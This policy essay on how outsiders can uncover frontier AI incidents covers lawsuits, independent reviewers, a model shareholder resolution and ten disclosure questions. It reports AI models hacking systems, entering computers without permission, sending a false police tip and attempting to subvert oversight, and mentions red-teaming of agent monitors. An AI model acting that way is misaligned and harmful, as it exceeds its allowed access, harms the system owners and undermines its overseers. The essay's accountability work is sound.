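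Companies can also disclose an incident but play down its significance. Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. A critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company later retreated from this claim. In its September assessment, Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned, though narrow in scope. When its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked. Anthropic published this transcript, so outsiders can judge the model's behaviour.

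### What would have revealed them sooner

No questionnaire could have uncovered the January incident before August, because Anthropic did not know about it. If asked in June, the company could honestly have said that it knew of no such case. A question about which records it had searched would have been more useful, since the answer might have revealed the gap. The incident came to light through preparations for an outside reviewer.

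Annual surveys and resolutions are too slow for incidents like the Medicare breach and the false tip. The Future of Life Institute published its latest survey answers in July, too early to cover much of what happened that summer. Shareholders could not have filed resolutions at OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither company was publicly traded.

California's reporting law would probably not have covered either incident, since neither seems to have injured anyone or caused catastrophic damage. The EU's code covers serious security breaches even without injuries, so it might have required OpenAI to tell officials about the Medicare breach within days of learning of it. The false tip was not a security breach, so the code probably would not have covered it. These rules make developers report to regulators, but a duty to tell whoever runs the affected system would have helped the Australian government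 and the Philadelphia police more, though only once the developer had noticed the incident.

The Hugging Face hack became public fastest, perhaps because the victim was a technology company that could run its own investigation. It also had the clearest effect on a developer's conduct. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI said on August 18 that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. No survey or shareholder resolution is known to have slowed a frontier developer.

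### The lawsuit against five developers

In November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen and two other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California state court in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. It cites the Medicare breach, the Philadelphia tip and the Hugging Face hack, among other incidents.

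The groups want an injunction, a court order that would make the companies stop or change their conduct. Unlike California's attorney general, they can't collect civil penalties under this law. They must also show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property. California's highest court made this easier for advocacy groups in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) by accepting that staff time spent responding to a harmful practice could count as such a loss. The companies will probably still ask the judge to dismiss the case.

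Much of the complaint relies on statements by the companies and their leaders. The groups quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's warning, in its amended prospectus of November 10, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic included the warning to protect itself from its investors, and others used it against the company within days.

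If the case survives, the groups can use discovery, which requires each side to give the other relevant evidence. They could demand internal incident reports and emails, send the companies written questions, and question staff under oath. A company can object that a request is irrelevant or too burdensome, but a judge decides and can penalise it for refusing to comply. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute tells companies they may skip a question because it is inconvenient. In California's existing investigation of OpenAI, the state says it learned of roughly three times as many losses of control as the public did, which suggests how much legal compulsion can reveal.

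The public may see little of what the groups obtain. Judges often let companies mark documents as confidential, so outsiders usually learn only what the parties file publicly or present at trial. Many cases settle before then, and those that continue can take years. Discovery also works best for documents that someone knows to ask for. In June, the only record of Anthropic's January incident was a transcript that nobody at the company had noticed. A judge would be unlikely to order Anthropic to hand over 481 million transcripts so that the groups could search for that one.

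### Reviewers whom the company selects

A reviewer working inside a company can search its records with the company's internal tools and ask staff about what they find. Six METR evaluators have had this kind of access at Anthropic since October, with company equipment and desks in its offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company can't veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can still require them to leave out some sensitive findings.

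Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help attackers. Anthropic wants evaluators to examine this material and publish their conclusions, with whatever evidence they can share. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

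Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR doesn't meet a reasonable standard of independence. Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It doesn't take payment from developers, but it accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a lot of money. It also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, which may matter more than the other points, though Gyges gives it the least weight. A bank can't do that to the government supervisors who work in its offices, a comparison Amodei himself had made.

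METR's record only partly supports this criticism. Its evaluators have publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and its monitoring weaker than it appeared, which a reviewer beholden to the company would be unlikely to do. But they also accepted the company's main conclusion about risk in May, October and November, and that conclusion may well have been right each time. METR's independence will be tested most when it thinks a risk is high and Anthropic has a model ready to sell.

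It would be hard to find expert reviewers with no ties to the industry. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced that he was about to join METR. He knows better than most outsiders where to look for problems, but he would also be reviewing the work of former colleagues. Using several reviewers would help. METR has already tried its approach at Google, Meta and OpenAI, which also gave it non-public information in a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies decided which of that information METR could publish, but METR says they had no editorial control over its report.

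The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors can also request an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not requested one for the August report.

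## Drafting a safety disclosure demand: a worked example

Outsiders without METR's access depend on what a developer chooses to answer, and a loosely worded demand makes it easy to reply without giving any information. The resolution and question list below illustrate tighter wording. Nobody has filed or sent either.

### A model resolution for Alphabet

> Resolved: Shareholders request that the Board of Directors publish a report on how it oversees severe risks from the Company's most capable AI models. The Board should publish it within one year of the annual meeting and every year after that, at reasonable cost, omitting proprietary or legally privileged information and details that would help an attacker. For the previous calendar year, the report should state:
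>
> - who could delay or stop the release or internal use of a model on safety grounds, who could overrule them, and how often each did so;
> - how many new models the Company released or began using internally, and how many of these it had first assessed against its Frontier Safety Framework;
> - what changes the Company made to the risk thresholds in that framework, and why; and
> - what kinds of information the Board left out of the report, and why.
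>
> Supporting statement: In 2026 Alphabet told shareholders that one of its teams had completed over 350 exercises to find unexpected risks in its AI. It did not say how many found a problem. An accident involving a frontier model could bring lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. Before that happens, shareholders need to know who can act on a warning. This proposal leaves the choice of tests, thresholds and release dates to management.

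The text uses about half of the 500 words allowed. The wording on cost and privileged information comes from the training data resolution that Alphabet (2026) printed in its proxy statement. Alphabet's founders could defeat the resolution by themselves, so a filer can expect the vote to yield at most a written reply from the board and a count of how other shareholders voted.

### Ten questions for any frontier developer

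The questions cover January 1 to December 31, 2026, and replies are due by March 31, 2027. "Internal use" means using a model for work that shapes the developer's own research, training or main computer systems, even if the public can use the same model. A "session" is one task that a model carries out with access to a computer.

1. How many models did you begin using internally? For how many had you already finished testing for dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour?
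2. For each model you released or began using internally, how did the test results compare with each threshold in your safety framework? Which version did you test, and were its safeguards on?
3. Which thresholds did you change? Give the old wording, the new wording and the reason. How many of your models would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one?
4. In which dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, does your most capable internal model clearly exceed your most capable public one?
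5. What percentage of changes to the code and data for training frontier models did a qualified person review before they took effect?
6. In how many sessions did a model enter a computer system without its owner's permission? How many sessions did you run, and what percentage of their records did you search?
7. For those incidents, what were the median and longest times before you discovered them? How long did you then take to tell the people affected?
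8. Who could stop a release or an internal use, and who could overrule them? How many times did anyone use either power?
9. How many major releases did the board or chief executive approve, and for how many had they first seen an estimate of what a 90-day delay would cost?
10. Which outside reviewers examined your models or risk reports? For each, could you stop them from publishing, and did anything you removed affect their conclusions?

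Several of these questions adapt published proposals. The definition of internal use and questions 4 and 5 draw on *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* by Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026). They name four disclosures that they think offer large benefits with little burden on companies, but only the one about human review requires a number. A company could meet another, about the safety measures for its internal models, by copying a paragraph from its safety framework. Question 9, on whether a company could afford to use its power to delay, adapts a test that Sharma suggests for boards.

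Investors' own lists are less specific about severe risks. *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Makinde and Lee), a briefing from the Canadian investor group SHARE, suggests ten issues to raise with companies. The issues include board oversight, outside audits and lobbying, but not dangerous capabilities or the power to stop a release.

A yearly reply would be too slow for some of this information. Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer's internal use changes significantly. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also suggests quarterly reports to regulators, with an update within 14 days if something undermines the developer's argument that a model is safe to use. A sender could ask for quarterly answers to the two questions about incidents and accept yearly answers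 to the rest.

### Turning a vague question into an answerable one

An answerable question defines what to count, over what period, and out of what total. Here is a question about incidents without any of these:

- **Vague question:** "How do you monitor your AI agents for unsafe behaviour?"
- **Likely answer:** "We use multiple layers of safeguards and continuously monitor our systems."
- **Answerable question:** "Between January 1 and December 31, 2026, in how many sessions did a model enter a computer system without its owner's permission, out of how many sessions whose records you searched?"

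The number of sessions searched matters because a developer that barely looks for incidents will find few. Suppose two developers each ran 10 million sessions. The first searched all of them and found four incidents. The second searched 500,000 (5%) and found one. That is 0.4 incidents per million sessions searched for the first developer and two per million for the second. One incident is too few to give a reliable rate, but readers would know not to take the lower count as a sign that the second developer had fewer incidents.

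The question about human review has a similar problem:

- **Vague question:** "Do people oversee the AI systems that help build your models?"
- **Likely answer:** "Yes. Human experts remain closely involved at every stage."
- **Answerable question:** "Of all the changes made in 2026 to the code and data for training your frontier models, what percentage did a qualified person read, with the power to reject them, before they took effect?"

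A high percentage can still mislead. If people reviewed 99% of 20,000 changes, they missed 200, which could include the most important ones. A reviewer might also approve a change after looking at it for only a few seconds. Charnock and colleagues therefore ask for the review methods as well as the share of changes reviewed.

Test results need a threshold for comparison. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* describes an independent analysis of the biological risk tests that OpenAI published for its o1-preview model. The analyst could not tell from the results whether the model met OpenAI's definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

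A developer can still answer a precisely worded question falsely. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to check a developer's report without access to its internal models. They argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later use the written record against them. That seems optimistic when an honest answer could delay a profitable product. This is one reason to ask about outside reviewers too.

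### Trade secrets

Developers have real secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues note that details about computing power and model families could reveal a company's research strategy, or tell rivals about a new model long before its release. If a developer disclosed that it was moving much of its computing power to internal research, its competitors might feel they had to do the same, which could accelerate the race that safety campaigners want to slow.

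The ten questions mostly avoid this problem by asking for counts, dates and percentages. A rival would learn little about how to train a model from the number of times someone stopped a release. A developer could also black out part of an answer and say what kind of information it removed and why.

OpenAI has already promised to publish much of what question 2 requests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to disclose the scope of testing, the results for each risk category it tracks, and its reasons for deploying a model. OpenAI may redact these disclosures to protect intellectual property or safety, but it would struggle to argue that the whole subject is secret.

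When even a summary would reveal too much, the developer can show the full answer to an outside reviewer. For its study of four developers in early 2026, METR set a one-month assessment window and stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers could not see the redacted material, but METR had seen it and could tell them whether it was important.

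A developer should be able to withhold its training methods, its exact allocations of computing power, and the abilities of a model that competitors don't know exists. It could reasonably give its answer to question 4 to a regulator or reviewer now and publish that answer once it announces the model.

### Information useful to attackers

A description of what a company's monitoring misses would help anyone trying to evade it, including dishonest employees. Delaney and colleagues add that a misbehaving AI model might read the description. They recommend that developers send regulators their reports on insider threats in a confidential annex. They point out that, for the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into their systems.

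Outsiders can still learn something from knowing that a test took place. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The public could learn this without learning how to exploit the vulnerabilities. A company can answer questions 6 and 7 in the same way, since a thief gains little from knowing that it took 40 days to discover an incident last spring.

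But the company should be free to withhold any weakness it has not fixed, the rules that trigger its alarms, and the names of people with access to model weights. Publishing even a simple attack success rate can be dangerous if it shows that one developer is a much easier target than the others. A reviewer should see that figure first, and the company should publish it only after fixing the problem.

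### Ordinary business

This objection, unlike the others, applies only to the resolution. Alphabet told shareholders in 2026 that AI is "fundamental to our core operations". That statement would help the company argue that release decisions belong to managers.

The model resolution is meant to avoid this objection by requesting information about the board's oversight of those decisions. The request for the number of models assessed is the part most open to challenge, so a cautious filer could drop it.

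Alphabet would have a much better case for excluding the resolution if the filer added all ten questions to it. A resolution asking shareholders to vote on how the company reviews code changes would be micromanagement, and the company should be able to exclude it. That is a good reason to send the detailed questions separately.

### Lack of financial importance

Companies can reasonably cite reporting standards to justify leaving things out. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft guide for companies, advises them to disclose only material information, meaning information that could reasonably be expected to influence readers' decisions. Too much detail can hide what matters. The guide also warns that measures of AI risk are at an early stage and that many risks are not suited to numerical measurement. A company could fairly ask what an investor would do differently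 after learning that people reviewed 94% of its code changes.

For many companies, the answer may be nothing. But a company whose value depends on frontier AI could lose customers, face large damages or have to withdraw its main product after one serious incident. So who can stop a release matters to investors, even if nobody can put a price on it. Partnership on AI itself suggests that companies consider explaining who has "ultimate authority" over AI and what would trigger the board's attention.

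For the less obvious questions, the sender could accept a "comply or explain" answer, in which the company either gives the figure or says why the figure would be uninformative. Delaney and colleagues recommend this for risk reports because readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the company's assessment. They cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5, where METR explained that the model's limited abilities made some sabotage tests unnecessary. A developer whose models are far weaker than those already available to the public could skip several questions by giving a similar explanation.

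### Legal liability for candid answers

Critics have already used OpenAI's disclosures against it in court, so a company lawyer could sensibly advise saying as little as possible. Charnock and colleagues, citing METR, also warn that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely, in case they find something they would have to disclose. If that happened, a public count of incidents would make everyone less safe.

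Directors can also be sued for disclosing too little. In November 2026 an investor sued Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and 12 others for allegedly not telling investors about risks from AI training data. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the suit connects those risks to $169.6 billion of share buybacks. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes what appears to be the same case, in which the investor alleges that the board ignored warnings and that Alphabet misled the public. These are only allegations, and they concern copyright and voice recordings, not catastrophic risks.

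The ten questions ask what happened and when, not whether anyone was negligent, which makes them less risky for a company to answer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments collect some sensitive figures confidentially, including the number of times AI systems try to subvert oversight, and perhaps publish only industry totals. This would protect companies that answer honestly, but readers couldn't tell which developer had the most incidents.

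A developer should be able to withhold its lawyers' advice, victims' personal details and the specifics of a case before a court. It could usually still count that case in its total.

### Duplication of existing reports

When shareholders asked Alphabet for a report on water use in 2026, its board called a separate report "duplicative and inefficient". Developers must also give California regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and New York will require similar ones. Answering another questionnaire takes time that safety staff could spend on safety work.

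If a company has already published the figure, it can reply with a link and a page number. The sender should count that as a full answer. Because of California's disclosure law, a link would answer most of question 3, though the linked document might not show how many models would have crossed the old threshold.

The objection fails when the existing report covers the same subject but doesn't contain the answer. In that case the extra work may be small. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers adapt their confidential summaries for publication and redact the sensitive parts.

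### Who could send the questions

A company has more reason to answer someone who can refuse it something. The main candidates differ in what they can withhold:

| Sender | What they can withhold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pension funds | Votes for directors, and money for new shares or bonds | Founders may control the vote |
| Business and government customers | New contracts and renewals | They may not want to give up the best model |
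| Insurers | Cover, or cover at a normal price | A rich developer can go without |
| Lenders | The next loan, or a low interest rate | Other lenders may ask fewer questions |
| Staff who own shares | Their votes and their labour | They could lose their jobs |

Pension funds have got some results by talking to companies privately. Makinde and Lee report that SHARE's discussions with the Canadian software company Open Text contributed to its decision to add AI risks to the written duties of its audit committee. SHARE's resolution asking Alphabet for a similar change attracted little support. Open Text is much smaller than Alphabet, and Makinde and Lee work for SHARE, so this is modest evidence for trying a letter before a resolution.

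Customers and insurers are better placed to ask about incidents. Partnership on AI's guide lists both among the main readers of incident reports, whereas only some investors are expected to use them. Sharma advises companies that buy AI to negotiate for notice when promised protections materially change, a right to have problems fixed and, where feasible, a right to end the contract. A large customer could also require the developer to report incidents within a few days. An insurer can ask about incidents before it agrees to cover a developer, and the policy may not pay out if the developer lies. The answers would usually stay private unless the customer or insurer negotiates the right to publish a summary.

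Lenders may have the most unused power. Makinde and Lee cite Morgan Stanley's estimates that companies and governments will spend nearly $3 trillion on data centres by 2028 and will have to borrow about half of it. A lender can write a duty to answer into the loan agreement, so that a false answer breaks the contract. It can also charge a higher interest rate if the borrower doesn't answer. An extra quarter of a percentage point on a $40 billion loan would cost the borrower $100 million a year, surely more than it would cost to answer ten questions. But the borrower is sometimes a data centre company that rents computers to the developer and knows little about its models. Lenders also care mainly about repayment, so they may be satisfied once the loan looks safe.

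Staff know best which questions would be hard to answer, though they must avoid revealing confidential information when they ask. At Alphabet, many would need to buy different shares before they could file a resolution. Google pays its employees partly in non-voting Class C shares, according to a resolution on the company's 2026 ballot. An engineer who owns only Class C shares can't file, even with $500,000 of them, though $25,000 of Class A shares held for a year would qualify an outsider.
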